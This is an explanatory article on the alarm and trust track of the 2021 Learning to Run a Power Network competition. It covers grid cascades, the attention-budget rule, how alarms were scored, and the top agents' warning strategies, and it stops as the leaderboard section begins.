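# The alarm and trust track of the 2021 Learning to Run a Power Network competition

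## What was the 2021 competition, and why did it ask agents to call for help?

Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) is a series of competitions in which computer programs operate a simulated electricity grid. RTE, the company that runs the French high-voltage grid, began the series in 2019, and other grid companies, universities and research institutes have since joined in. For the 2021 edition, "L2RPN with Trust", the organisers added a second task. An entrant's program, called an agent, still had to keep the grid running for a week of simulated time at low cost. It could now also send an alarm to warn that it might soon fail, and name the area where it predicted trouble. Alarms counted for 30% of the score, and an "attention budget", which stood in for a human operator, limited how many an agent could send. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2022),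 the organisers' account, presents the competition as a step towards assistants that control-room operators could come to trust.

### How an overload becomes a blackout

A transmission grid carries power at very high voltage from generators to substations, where transformers lower the voltage for local distribution. Operators monitor and run the grid from a control room 24 hours a day. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020), a guide for newcomers to the competition series, lists three things that operators must keep within bounds: the current through each piece of equipment, the voltage, and the balance between generation and demand. In the competition, the agents had to manage only the current, while the simulator handled the voltage and the balance.

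A current I heats a line of resistance R at the rate I²R, so doubling the current quadruples the heat. A hot line expands and sags, and if it comes too close to the ground, electricity can jump across the gap. Kelly and colleagues name this as the cause of the 2003 blackout in North America. Protection equipment therefore disconnects, or "trips", a line that stays above its limit for too long. Power spreads over all the available paths according to their resistance, and operators can't direct it from a particular generator to a particular customer, so when a line trips, its power moves to the remaining lines. This may push another line over its limit. That line then trips too and loads the rest further. Engineers call this sequence a cascading failure.

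Europe had a real cascading failure about six months before the competition opened. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission companies, reports in *System separation in the Continental Europe Synchronous Area on 8 January 2021* (2021) that it began at a substation in Ernestinovo, Croatia. Too high a current there tripped a coupler, the switch that joins two of a substation's busbars (the metal bars to which its lines connect). The flows shifted to neighbouring lines and overloaded them, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Breakdown of Continental Europe Synchronous Area started in Croatia*. At 14:04:48 a line between Subotica and Novi Sad in Serbia tripped, and more lines followed. By 14:05:08 the European grid had split in two, with the north-western part short of about 6.3 gigawatts.

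A person can't think through a problem in twenty seconds, so operators do most of their work earlier. They try to run the grid so that it would stay within its limits after the loss of any single line or generator, a standard known as N-1. When a line does exceed its limit, they usually have some minutes to respond, and Kelly and colleagues rank the remedies by cost. The cheapest are switching a line in or out and splitting or joining the busbars of a substation. A split turns one meeting point of lines into two, so power arriving on some lines can leave only by certain others, which changes the flows in the surrounding grid. Changing the output of generators comes next and costs money, because it overrides what the electricity market had arranged. Cutting off customers is the last resort.

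Operators underuse the cheap remedies because there are too many combinations to search by hand. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) reports that an operator at RTE thinks of a candidate solution, mostly from experience, and checks it in a simulation tool. A program that could search the combinations quickly would clearly be useful.

### The simulated grid

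The competition grid was about a third of the IEEE 118-bus system, a standard test case with 118 substations. *Available environments*, part of the documentation for the Grid2Op simulation software, lists 36 substations, 59 lines, 22 generators and 37 loads. Some of the loads represent connections to the part of the original grid that the organisers left out. Renewable sources supplied up to 20% of the energy. The simulation advanced in five-minute steps, and each scenario covered one week of demand, generation, maintenance and line outages, or 2,016 steps. Entrants could train their agents on the equivalent of about 50 years of this data, or 250 years with the larger download. The final test used 24 scenarios that they had not seen.

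At every step the agent received the complete state of the grid, including the flow on each line and the production and consumption at each point. It then chose an action or did nothing. The software checked the choice against the rules, calculated the resulting power flows and returned the next state. The agent could choose from more than 70,000 discrete actions, most of which were ways to arrange a substation. At a substation with two busbars, every extra line, generator or load doubles the number of possible arrangements, so a few well-connected substations account for a great many of the actions. The agent could also raise or lower generators and curtail renewable output, using a continuous set of actions with 20 dimensions.

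Several rules limited what an agent could do at once. It could rearrange only one substation per time step, could not touch the same equipment more than once in 15 minutes, and had to wait some hours before reconnecting a line that had dropped out. An agent with several overloads therefore had to deal with them one after another, with a time limit on each. According to Marot's 2022 slides, *Trustworthy, robust and adaptable AI assistant for grid operations*, the agent had two time steps to react to an overload. In the published paper, an overloaded line disconnects automatically after about 15 minutes, which agrees with the slides if the line disconnects at its third overloaded step in a row.

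A scenario ended early if demand at any substation could no longer be met, a failure called "game over" in the software. Losing supply at one substation counted as a failure just as a collapse of the whole grid did. An agent could not cut off a few customers to save the rest, as a real operator can in an emergency.

Before committing to an action, an agent could simulate its effect on the present state, much as an operator would with a study tool. According to Grid2Op, forecasts in these earlier environments reached only one step ahead, and the agent could not see later demand or the next outage. This is the important limitation for the alarm task, because an agent could find by trial that it had no good move now but had to estimate whether it would still have one in half an hour.

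Lines also went out of service for planned maintenance, or because a separate program, the opponent, disconnected them in attacks that imitated faults and sabotage. The opponent could attack ten of the 59 lines, one at a time and about once a day on average, and each attack lasted between two and eight hours. In 2020 attacks had come exactly once a day and lasted four hours. For 2021 the organisers made both the times and the durations random so that agents could not learn the pattern. Grid2Op's *Opponent Modeling* describes the method, which keeps the chance of a new attack constant from step to step. At one attack a day that chance is roughly 1 in 288, and a morning without an attack does not make one more likely in the afternoon. The opponent was more likely to attack heavily loaded lines, by a factor of at most four. Every entrant faced attacks at the same times and of the same length,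 though not necessarily on the same lines. Although an agent could not foresee an attack, it could work out which attacks it would not survive.

The simulation leaves out much of what happens on a real grid, most importantly voltage problems, which can cause blackouts. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that ENTSO-E's expert panel traced the blackout of Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 to a failure of voltage management. An agent built for this competition could not have helped in that case, and its alarms would warn only of problems that begin with an overloaded line.

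### Leagues, prizes and dates

The competition was part of the 2021 International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling (ICAPS) and ran on CodaLab, a website that hosts such contests. It drew about 100 participants, compared with more than 300 in 2020. It had two leagues, one for new entrants and one open to anyone. ICAPS (2021) lists prizes of $4,500 for the winner of the new entrants' league, $7,500 for the winner of the open league and $1,000 for the best student, a total of $13,000.

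Both leagues opened on 1 July 2021 with a warm-up phase, when entrants could try out their agents and report bugs. From 27 July they could test them on validation scenarios, chosen by the same rules as the final ones. In the test phase, the organisers ran each entrant's last successful submission once on the hidden scenarios. This phase began on 22 September for the new entrants' league and on 13 October for the open league, according to the leagues' separate CodaLab pages, both titled *L2RPN ICAPS 2021* (2021). Two days after its test phase began, each league entered a "legacy" phase, in which latecomers could compare their results with the winners'.

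The calendar on the organisers' site, L2RPN's *Competitions*, differs a little. It lists a start on 25 June, a single test from 22 to 24 September, and the announcement of the winners on 10 October. The organisers probably gave the open league three more weeks than planned, since their later paper dates the results to mid-October.

### Why an assistant and not an autopilot

The case for alarms starts with the 2020 competition. One of its tracks used the same grid, also with an opponent, and had 24 scenarios, 9 of which no agent finished. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) examined the state of the grid at the point of failure in each of the nine. Four seemed hard but manageable by switching alone, three would have needed changes in generation as well, and two looked close to impossible with the tools the agents had.

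The organisers worried that an agent could handle very hard situations and then fail in one a human could solve, as happened in one of those weeks, in December. At six in the morning the opponent cut a very high voltage line that supplied much of one corner of the grid. Only the eventual winner, an agent from the Chinese company Baidu, kept the grid running. It made 20 moves in four hours, some of them in combinations of three to five. The organisers described parts of this as superhuman, because operators find it hard to study combinations more than three moves deep. The agent then failed after a new attack, in a situation that the organisers wrote "a human could most probably have solved".

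That last remark deserves some caution because it is a judgement, not the result of a trial. The same review lists this week as one of two that looked nearly impossible without further tools, such as the option to shed load. Both statements can be true if the imagined human had those tools and the agent did not. The example would then be weaker evidence of human skill than the organisers suggest, but it would still support a handover, since the person in the control room has remedies that the agent lacks.

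The 2020 results show that an agent can perform very well on average and still fail in a good share of difficult weeks. The same was true in 2021, when the two best entries each failed 8 of the 24 scenarios. An operator who knows only an agent's average performance cannot tell whether it will cope in the current hour. Marot concludes in the slides that nobody will deploy such an agent to run a grid by itself, and that operators will not trust it.

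Better agents would weaken that argument, but RTE's researchers have another that does not depend on failure rates. In the 2020 paper on assistants, Marot and colleagues hold that a fully autonomous grid "falls short" because someone has to coordinate with others, explain decisions and answer for them, and that for now only people can reasonably do this. They still want operators to have help. Control rooms have added more and more screens over the years, and the researchers think operators cannot keep supervising everything on a grid that has more variable generation and runs closer to its limits.

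The same authors also discuss the dangers of this kind of help. People who rely on persuasive recommendations gradually lose their own expertise. They can also drop "out of the loop" when the automation works so well for so long that they stop following what it does. When it finally hands over control, they don't know what the problem is or where it is.

The alarm is the organisers' answer to part of this. They reason that an imperfect agent could still be useful if the operator knew when to take over. The operator would also not have to watch the grid constantly, which may be physiologically impossible anyway. They illustrate the idea with a chart whose axes are how well an agent runs the grid and the share of its failures that it warns of in time (its warned-failure rate). Earlier winners had made progress only on the first axis. In the organisers' view, trust becomes possible when an agent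 does well enough on both.

Each alarm uses up part of a budget, because an agent that sends one at every disturbance leaves the operator no better off than before. An agent that sends no alarm until the end creates the out-of-the-loop problem, so a failure without a valid warning carries a heavy penalty.

I would be a mistake to credit the alarm with more than that.

The alarm addresses the handover but doesn't improve the skill of the person who takes over. For that, RTE's researchers recommend regular training and solving problems by hand, which a score for agents can't measure.

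### The model of trust

To turn "trust" into rules, the organisers borrowed the Trust Equation from consulting. It first appeared in *The Trusted Advisor*, a 2000 book co-written by Charles H. Green, and defines trustworthiness as the sum of credibility, reliability and intimacy, divided by self-orientation: T = (C + R + I) / S. *The Trust Equation* (Green, 2008) explains how these terms apply between a client and a consultant. The organisers redefined three of them for agents.

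| Term | Between client and consultant | Between operator and agent | Rule in the competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Words and credentials | The agent is transparent and explains what it proposes | An alarm has to come at the right time and name the right area |
| Reliability | Consistent actions that match the words | The agent acts consistently in similar situations and recognises its limits | The score for running the grid, together with the scoring of alarms |
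| Intimacy | How safe the client feels in sharing things | A good working relationship over time, with the right amount of contact | The attention budget |
| Self-orientation | Selfishness, and where the adviser's attention lies | Left out | None |

Reliability transfers best, because one can observe whether an agent keeps the grid running, and a warning before a failure is reasonable evidence about whether the agent can recognise its limits. Marot and colleagues distinguish two ways for an agent to convey those limits. It can attach a confidence level to every action and leave the operator to interpret it. They chose the other, in which the agent stays quiet until its confidence is low and then raises a signal, as some automated cars do when the driver should take the wheel.

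The other two terms, credibility and intimacy, match the competition's rules less closely. Credibility was supposed to involve explanation, but agents only had to point to one of three areas of the grid, which tells an operator where to look but not why. Intimacy changed the most, from a client's sense of safety to a budget that falls with each alarm and recovers over time. The budget reflects the fact that people tire of interruptions, but it falls by the same amount whether an alarm was helpful or useless.

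The omission of the fourth term, self-orientation, is harder to excuse. The organisers define trust as a person's belief that the agent will act in that person's best interest, together with a willingness to be vulnerable to what it does. Self-orientation is the part of Green's equation closest to this definition, yet no competition rule represented it. The organisers also stopped adding the terms together. In Green's sum, strong credibility can make up for weak intimacy, but the organisers require high levels of all three remaining terms before a person can trust an agent.

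Marot and colleagues did not test this model on operators. They illustrate it with curves showing what they expect to happen in an imaginary case, in which an agent repeatedly proposes one of five actions. Unexplained conflicts with the operator's expectations reduce intimacy, and different proposals in the same situation reduce reliability. The levels recover once the agent sends relevant warnings. The competition could measure whether agents sent alarms at the right time and for the right area, but the organisers assumed that such alarms would affect an operator's trust.

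## How could an agent raise an alarm, and how many could it afford?

An agent could raise an alarm as part of the action it submitted at each time step. Alongside any switching or change in generation, it could mark where it expected trouble by choosing one or more of three areas of the grid, which the organisers had drawn in advance. An average area held twelve substations and about twenty lines, so an operator would still have a lot to search even after a correct alarm.

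Marot and colleagues describe an agent that names a single area in an alarm, but the software also accepts two or three at once. An agent that was unsure which area to name still did better to guess a single one, because the scoring code gives the bonus for naming the right area only to alarms that name one area (RTE, *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alarmReward*).

The alarm had no effect on the grid. No simulated person read it or stepped in, and the agent had to keep operating as if it had raised no alarm. Marot and colleagues present the areas as a basis for interaction with an operator who could act on the information, but the competition did not include that interaction. In a control room, an operator who took a warning seriously might prevent the failure, and nobody could then tell whether the agent would have failed alone. Because nobody intervened in the competition, the organisers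 could compare each warning with what happened next, although they could not learn whether it would have helped an operator.

In the current version of RTE's code for the simulated environment, each time step registers the agent's alarm before carrying out the opponent's attack. The agent sees the attack only in its next observation, so its first alarm in response comes five minutes after the line is disconnected. The same code also replaces an illegal action with "do nothing", which discards any alarm in that action. An agent that tried to rearrange the same substation twice in quick succession could lose an alarm this way. The code makes an exception for the alerts of the 2023 competition, which it keeps even when the rest of the action is illegal.

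### What an agent could observe about its alarms

At every time step the agent received some information about its own alarms, which Grid2Op's *Observation* lists:

- its current attention budget
- the number of steps since its last successful alarm, or -1 if it had not yet sent one
- the number of steps since its last successful alarm for each area
- whether the software had just refused an alarm for lack of budget

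The observations also included a true-or-false value for whether an alarm had counted towards the score. It could become true only in the observation that followed a failure, which was too late to guide the agent in that scenario, but an entrant could still use it to train an agent.

A refused alarm produces an error named NotEnoughAttentionBudget. Its definition, in RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Exceptions.attentionBudgetExceptions*, puts "human operator" in quotation marks, which is fair because the observation contains nothing about a person. The agent could not find out whether the operator was busy, had read the last alarm or had agreed with it. It could judge the operator's attention only by the budget, and by checking that first, it could avoid sending alarms that the software would refuse.

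### The budget rule

Marot and colleagues write α_t for the attention budget at time step t. The budget changes at each step according to whether the agent raises an alarm:

α_{t+1} = α_t − κ, if the agent raises an alarm

α_{t+1} = min(A, α_t + μ), if it does not

Here κ is the amount an alarm takes from the budget, μ is the amount the budget grows per step and A is the budget's cap. The organisers set κ = 1, A = 3 and growth of 1.5 per day. A day has 288 steps, so μ = 1/192, and the budget takes 192 steps, or 16 hours, to grow enough for one alarm.

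The software rejects an alarm when the budget is below 1, the cost of an alarm. The paper's wording is slightly stricter and requires a budget "above" the cost. But the paper also allows three alarms in a row (A/κ), and the third is raised when the budget is exactly 1. The two readings differ by a single time step.

The paper does not give the starting budget. The most likely figure is 2, which appears in RTE's *generate_sample.py* (2021), a script that produces sample runs on a smaller grid of 14 substations. The script uses the same alarm cost, budget growth and budget cap as the competition. If the competition also started at 2, an agent that sent no alarms would have reached the cap after 16 hours. The environment resets the budget for each scenario, so an agent could not save alarms from one week for the next.

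It could not save up many alarms within a week either, because the budget stops growing at the cap. An agent that has sent no alarms since Monday has three available on Sunday, the same number as one that used its whole budget on Thursday and has sent none since.

### Three alarms in one evening

Suppose the opponent cuts a line on Monday evening, when the agent has a full budget. The agent finds no good remedy and raises an alarm at each of the next three time steps.

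| Time | Budget | What the agent does or could do |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 19:00 | 3 | Sends the first alarm |
| Monday 19:05 | 2 | Sends the second alarm |
| Monday 19:10 | 1 | Sends the third alarm |
| Monday 19:15 | 0 | Cannot send an alarm |
| Tuesday 11:15 | 1 | Could send one alarm |
| Wednesday 03:15 | 2 | Could send two alarms |
| Wednesday 19:15 | 3 | Has a full budget again |

The agent has to wait 16 hours before it can send another alarm and 48 hours for a full budget. Spreading the alarms out would not make the next one available sooner. If the agent sent them at 19:00, 19:30 and 20:00, the budget would grow slightly between alarms, leaving 0.05 after the third. The fourth would still become available at 11:15 on Tuesday, because the agent needs 192 steps without an alarm in either case.

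If the agent survives the evening, it cannot raise an alarm during the night or most of the next morning. Once the first attack is over, the opponent has a 1 in 288 chance of starting another at each step, so the probability of a new attack before 11:15 is roughly 30% to 45%, depending on how long the first one lasts.

### How many alarms a week allows

A scenario has 2,016 time steps, so growth adds at most 2,016/192 = 10.5 to the budget, enough for ten alarms. A starting budget of 2 raises the maximum to twelve. An agent can raise all twelve only if it spaces them steadily enough to lose little growth to the budget cap.

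The opponent attacked about seven times a week, so an agent with twelve alarms could, on average, raise one for every attack and have some left over. An agent therefore did not have to work out which attacks were dangerous to stay within the budget, except when several came close together.

An agent had to choose when to raise alarms during an attack. An alarm counted only if it came between ten minutes and an hour before the failure, so each one covered about 50 minutes, while an attack lasted between two and eight hours. Even with a full budget, an agent could cover at most two and a half hours of a long attack. Random alarms would have been almost useless, since twelve of them would cover at most 10 of the 168 hours in a week.

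In practice, the small budget available at any one time mattered more than the weekly total. The two best entries averaged only 0.63 and 0.78 alarms a day, about half of what the budget's growth allowed, yet the second entry's budget was below 1 for a tenth of the time.

### What the budget represents

The survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the budget as a way to avoid overactive agents. Marot and colleagues also had the out-of-the-loop problem in mind, and they present the budget as a way to make agents consider the operator's state.

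The equation limits how often an agent can raise an alarm, but it doesn't reduce the budget of an agent that raises too few. The budget is highest after a long silence, which makes sense if attention recovers with rest. But if people lose track of a system that never requires their attention, an operator who has received no alarm for six days could be the least ready to take over, and the equation would still put this operator's attention at its maximum. The competition discouraged silence only through the score, which penalized a failure without a valid alarm.

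The rule also deducts 1 from the budget for every alarm, regardless of the time of day, how busy the operator is, or whether the agent names the right area, the wrong one or all three. The budget doesn't belong to any one operator either, since a full recovery takes 48 hours and several shifts would pass through the control room in that time.

### The gap between the budget and the trust model

In the organisers' model of trust, relevant warnings increase the intimacy between operator and agent, and irrelevant ones reduce it. The organisers expect a more accurate agent to build trust and leave the operator with more attention to give. But the budget equation has no term for accuracy, so a correct alarm doesn't restore any of the budget.

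Within the competition, this omission made less difference than one might expect. When an alarm was valid, the failure followed within an hour, the scenario ended and the budget was reset for the next scenario, so a refund would have come too late to use. The alarms that left an agent short of budget later in the week were mostly those that no failure had followed, so the fixed deduction worked largely as a penalty for false alarms.

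In a control room, the grid keeps running after a good warning, and the same people go on working with the same agent. If the competition's rules applied there, an agent that had just helped its operators avoid a blackout would have to wait as long for its next alarm as one that had disturbed them for nothing. To represent the trust model properly, the organisers would have needed scenarios that continue after a useful warning, and therefore some simulated response from the operator.

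They could more easily have added an extra deduction for false alarms, which the software would apply if an hour passed without a failure. But an alarm with no failure after it is not always a mistake. The agent may have been close to failure and then recovered, and an operator might have been glad of the warning.

Marot and colleagues present the budget as a proposal and say little about why it takes this form. They note that it is compatible with a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical framework for reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the chosen action. A single number that rises and falls by fixed amounts fits this framework easily, and an agent can learn to manage it. But the framework does not require every alarm to reduce the budget by the same amount. The observation already included the time since the last alarm, so a deduction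 for false alarms would have fitted too.

They justify the cap by saying that human attention is limited, but they do not explain why an alarm should take 1 from the budget, why the budget should grow by 1.5 a day or why it should stop at 3. These values are not based on measurements of operators. Yet their conclusion calls the result a "realistic active warning environment" that explicitly considers operators' mental workload. "Realistic" is too strong for the attention budget. The budget gives agents a reason to be selective, which is useful in a competition, but it would take experiments with people to show how many alarms a real operator could handle in a day and how long that person would need to recover from three in one evening.

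## How was an alarm turned into points?

The software calculated one alarm score per scenario, at the moment the scenario ended. Marot and colleagues distinguish three outcomes:

| How the scenario ended | Alarm score |
|---|---|
| The agent completed the week | 100 |
| The agent failed after a valid alarm | Up to 100, depending on the timing and the area |
| The agent failed without a valid alarm | −200 |

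An agent that completed the week got the full 100 points regardless of how many alarms it had sent. The organisers scored it this way because they thought avoiding a failure should always be favoured. False alarms lowered an agent's score only if it later failed and no longer had the budget for the alarm that would have counted.

An agent could get 100 points for a failure, the same as for a completed week, if it sent an alarm at the ideal time and named the right area. The rule therefore does not quite put avoiding a failure first, since the two weeks would differ only in their operational score. A failure without a valid alarm scored 300 points less than either.

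An agent that never sent an alarm would get 100 points for each week it completed and −200 for each failure, so it would average zero if it completed two weeks out of three. The two best entries each completed 16 of 24 weeks, so any average alarm score they had above zero came from warning of failures.

### When an alarm counted

The ideal alarm came 35 minutes, or seven time steps, before the failure. The organisers wanted to give an operator time for a fairly complex study and an informed decision. They ruled out alarms in the last ten minutes, when an operator could no longer do such a study, and alarms more than an hour ahead, which they considered not selective enough. Between these limits, an alarm earned fewer points the further it was from the 35-minute mark. The organisers give no measurements to support the choice of 35 minutes and write that future competitions might adjust it.

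The points fall off equally on both sides of the best time, so an alarm 55 minutes before a failure earns the same as one 15 minutes before. An operator would probably prefer 55 minutes' warning, because 15 minutes is barely enough time for a study. The organisers, however, object to early alarms because an agent could send them with only a vague idea of when the failure would come.

An alarm sent too early scored no better than no alarm. In one January week, the second-placed entry sent its last alarm 15 steps, or 75 minutes, before it failed. It didn't have the budget to send another and received −200 points.

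The agent's own moves could also invalidate its alarm. If they delayed the failure by an hour or more, the alarm became too old and the agent needed a new one.

If an agent sent several valid alarms before the same failure, only the highest-scoring one counted. This helped an agent that could not tell whether it would fail in 20 minutes or in 50. It could send one alarm immediately and another 15 minutes later if the grid was still running. The first alarm would be valid if the failure came after 20 minutes, and the second would be ideally timed if it came after 50.

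### The paper and the software use different curves

Write L for the number of minutes between the alarm and the failure. The formula in the paper is then

alarm score = 100 × (1 − |35 − L| / 25) × F

where F is 1 if the alarm names the right area and 0.67 if it does not. The score falls in a straight line on each side of the ideal time, by 20 points for every five minutes if the area is right. The preprint that Marot and colleagues posted in October 2021 has the same formula as the journal version of 2022.

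The simulation software has a different one. It includes a general alarm reward that entrants could use to train their agents, and in RTE's code for it, the score depends on the square of the distance from the ideal time. With the competition's window, and scaled to 100 points, it becomes

alarm score = 100 × (1 − (d / 5)²) × F

where d is the distance in time steps between the alarm and the ideal time. On this curve an alarm that is five minutes off loses only 4 points, and the losses grow towards the edges of the window. The table compares the two formulas, with the software's area factor set to two thirds, the value that fits the published results.

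| Minutes before the failure | d | Software, right area | Software, wrong area | Paper, right area | Paper, wrong area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0 | 100 | 66.7 | 100 | 67 |
| 30 or 40 | 1 | 96 | 64 | 80 | 53.6 |
| 25 or 45 | 2 | 84 | 56 | 60 | 40.2 |
| 20 or 50 | 3 | 64 | 42.7 | 40 | 26.8 |
| 15 or 55 | 4 | 36 | 24 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 10 or 60 | 5 | −200 | −200 | 0 | 0 |

The competition's results show that it used the quadratic curve. Marot and colleagues list the timing of the best alarm and the score for each failure of the two best entries. Alarms 8, 9 and 4 steps ahead earned 64, 56 and 42.7 points, which match the software's values for a wrong area. The paper's formula would have given 53.6, 40.2 and 26.8 points for a wrong area, or 80, 60 and 40 for the right one. The results also show that the area factor was two thirds, which the paper rounds to 0.67. An alarm 4 steps ahead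 earns 64 points on the quadratic curve if the area is right, and 64 × 0.67 is 42.9, not 42.7.

The quadratic curve is also in an earlier release of RTE's code, so the paper's formula is more likely a slip or a simplification than a record of older rules. The choice of formula makes little difference to the final ranking. The straight-line formula would have lowered the winner's final score by about half a point and the runner-up's by about two thirds of a point.

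Reproducing the scores also requires changing Grid2Op's default settings. By default, the ideal alarm comes 12 steps (one hour) before the failure, and the window extends 12 steps to either side of that time, for a total of two hours. A parameter file can override these values, and the competition must have done so. Under the defaults, the January alarm, which came 75 minutes before the failure, would have been close to the ideal time and earned at least 62 points.

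### Five minutes at the edge of the window

Both curves reach zero at 10 and 60 minutes before the failure. If the timing score is exactly zero, RTE's code treats the alarm as invalid and gives the agent the minimum score. An alarm therefore had to come between 15 and 55 minutes before the failure, so only nine time steps counted. The paper's interval, however, includes both end points, so by that definition an alarm exactly ten minutes ahead would be valid and earn zero points.

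The score drops steeply when an alarm comes too late. An alarm three steps before the failure earns 24 points even if it names the wrong area, but an alarm two steps before it earns −200. That five-minute difference changes the score by 224 points, while valid alarms differ by at most 76 points, from 24 to 100.

Together, the two best entries had seven failures without a valid alarm. In six of these, three for each entry, the best alarm came exactly two steps before the end. If those six failures had earned zero points instead of −200, each entry's final score would have been 7.5 points higher.

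The protection rules probably explain why so many alarms came at two steps. An agent that waits for an overload before sending an alarm has only about ten minutes until the line trips, unless it can relieve the line. Marot and colleagues report that the late alarms often followed a strong attack on a high-voltage line. For its alarm to be valid in such a case, an agent had to predict the overload or keep the grid running for at least one more step.

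### How the software decided that an area was right

The general alarm reward in RTE's code checks whether the alarm named an area where the final cascade began. It identifies these areas from the lines that the protection equipment disconnected first. An alarm that names one of these areas gets the full score for its timing.

The right area is therefore the one where the first line trips, even if the opponent attacked or customers lost their supply elsewhere. If an attack in one area pushes power onto a line in another and that line trips, an agent that names the attacked area is wrong. More than one area can be right, because the code allows a line to belong to several areas and lines in different areas can trip at the same moment.

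The code skips this comparison for an alarm that names two or three areas, so such an alarm earns the same as one for the wrong area. According to a comment in the code, an alarm like this does not discriminate between areas. Without this rule, an agent could always include the right area by naming all three. At the ideal time, a random guess at a single area earns 77.8 points on average if only one of the three is right, against 66.7 for naming several. The rule also makes the published scores harder to interpret, because the two-thirds factor applies both when an agent named the wrong area and when it named more than one.

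The code contains another rule that the paper leaves out. If no line tripped at the time of the failure, the agent gets the minimum score, whatever alarms it sent. A scenario can end without a line tripping when the agent makes an impossible change. Grid2Op's documentation describes actions that would require generators to raise their output faster than they physically can, for instance after the agent curtails too much renewable power at once. By default, such an action ends the scenario. Marot and colleagues describe the alarm as a proxy for recognising an upcoming cascading failure, so giving no credit when there was no cascade is consistent with that purpose. But a control room operator would presumably want a warning in that case too.

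It is not certain that the competition applied these two rules in exactly this form. Its scoring program, which Grid2Op includes under the name ScoreICAPS2021, takes the alarm score from a separate class called _AlarmScore and multiplies it by 100. The published results confirm that this class used the quadratic curve. They also show two differences from the general reward:

| | General alarm reward, times 100 | Competition |
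|---|---|---|
| Failure without a valid alarm | −100 | −200 |
| Factor for a wrong area | One half | Two thirds |

The results cannot confirm the test for the right area, because a score shows only whether an alarm got full credit, not why. They also do not show what happened when no line tripped, because the timing of the alarms explains every −200 that the two best entries received.

An entrant who trained an agent on the general reward with its default values would have penalized an unwarned failure too lightly and given the area more weight than the competition did.

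### From the alarm score to the final score

For each scenario, Grid2Op's scoring program combined the alarm score with the operational score:

scenario score = 0.7 × operational score + 0.3 × alarm score

The final score was the average over the 24 test scenarios. The operational score is based on what Grid2Op calls the grid operation cost, where lower is better. The scoring program compares this cost with reference runs of the same scenario, including one by an agent that does nothing, to convert it into a score where higher is better.

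Alarms could affect a scenario's result more than their 30% weight suggests, because the alarm score has a wider range than the operational score. The operational score runs from −100 to 100, so after weighting it can move the result by 140 points. The alarm score runs from −200 to 100 and can move the result by 90. Alarms thus account for 90 of the 230 points between the worst and best possible results, or 39%.

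Take a scenario in which the opponent cuts a line on a Thursday at 15:00. The agent keeps the grid running for a while, but at 16:10 a line in area 2 trips, others follow and the scenario ends. The agent had a full attention budget and sent three alarms:

| Time | Area named | Minutes before the failure | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:05 | 2 | 65 | None, because it came too early |
| 15:35 | 1 and 2 | 35 | 100 × 2/3 = 66.7 |
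| 15:50 | 2 | 20 | 100 × (1 − (3/5)²) = 64 |

Only the best alarm counts, so the alarm score is 66.7. Although the alarm at 15:50 specifies the right area, it scores slightly lower than the one at 15:35, which specifies two areas but comes at the ideal time. If the operational score for the week is 10, the scenario score is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 66.7 = 27.

With different alarms, the same failure could have led to quite different results:

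| Alarms before the failure | Alarm score | Scenario score |
|---|---|---|
| One at 15:35, naming only area 2 | 100 | 7 + 30 = 37 |
| The three alarms above | 66.7 | 7 + 20 = 27 |
| One at 15:55, naming area 1 | 24 | 7 + 7.2 = 14.2 |
| Only the one at 15:05, or none at all | −200 | 7 − 60 = −53 |

In this scenario, a perfect warning scores 90 points more than no warning, whatever the operational score. Averaged over 24 scenarios, that is a difference of 3.75 points in the final score. An agent that failed without warning would have needed about 129 more operational points in the same week to make up the difference, well over half of the operational range.

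Any valid alarm earned most of the 3.75 points. The least valuable one, sent 15 or 55 minutes ahead and naming the wrong area, was worth 2.8 points more in the final score than no valid alarm. Better timing and the right area could add at most another 0.95. At the ideal time, naming the right area was worth about 0.4 points per failure.

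## How did the two best entries decide when to warn, and how well did they do?

Xd_silly won the competition and SupremaciaChina came second. Each agent, named after its team, completed 16 of the 24 test weeks and failed the other 8. According to Marot and colleagues, Xd_silly sent a valid alarm before five of its failures (63%) and SupremaciaChina before four (50%). Both decided when to warn mainly from overloads that had already appeared, but Xd_silly first looked for a way to resolve them, while SupremaciaChina was quick to send an alarm.

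### Xd_silly: an alarm when the search finds no remedy

When a line was overloaded, Xd_silly looked for a sequence of up to four actions that would bring the flows back within their limits. It could not simulate every sequence, since even 200 possible actions make 1.6 billion sequences of four. Instead, a neural network quickly predicted how each action would change the spare capacity on the lines. The agent used these predictions to pick the most promising sequences, then checked them in the simulator.

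The agent raised an alarm only when none of the sequences looked likely to relieve the overload, and it waited at least three time steps (15 minutes) between alarms.

An alarm from Xd_silly thus indicated fairly clearly that there was an overload the agent could not solve. An operator could not infer that no remedy existed, because both of the best agents drew on actions that the winning agent of 2020 had learned to use, and an action outside their set might still work.

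The search covered the next 20 minutes and did not explicitly account for uncertainty, so a new attack could make a sequence fail even if it had worked in the simulator. The method also gave no warning as long as nothing was overloaded, even if losing one more line would have brought the grid down.

### SupremaciaChina: rules and a 70% threshold

SupremaciaChina was a greedy agent, meaning it chose the action that looked best at the current step without planning ahead. It used rules and simulation to select from a prepared database of effective actions.

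Its alarm module had two parts. The rule-based part checked for overloads and lines out of service, and required at least five time steps (25 minutes) between alarms. The other part was a trained model that estimated, as a percentage, how appropriate an alarm would be at that moment, and the agent could send one if the estimate exceeded 70%. Marot and colleagues do not specify how the two parts worked together, for instance whether both had to agree.

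They report that adding the trained model to the rules improved the alarm score by a few points on the validation scenarios. Three points of alarm score add 0.9 points to the final score, slightly more than SupremaciaChina's lead over the third-placed team. If the improvement carried over to the test, the team may have placed second rather than third because of the model.

A longer minimum gap between alarms made a full budget last longer. If Xd_silly sent three alarms as fast as its rule allowed, they would go out over 30 minutes, and at least one would be valid for any failure between 15 and 85 minutes after the first. SupremaciaChina's three would take 50 minutes and cover failures up to 105 minutes after the first. SupremaciaChina still ran short of budget far more often, because it started sending alarms at almost any overload, without first checking whether a few moves would solve the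 problem.

### The leaderboard

Marot and colleagues published the scores of the five best entries. The last column below is an upper limit calculated from the alarm score. The maximum over 24 weeks is 2,400 points, and each failure without a valid alarm subtracts 300.

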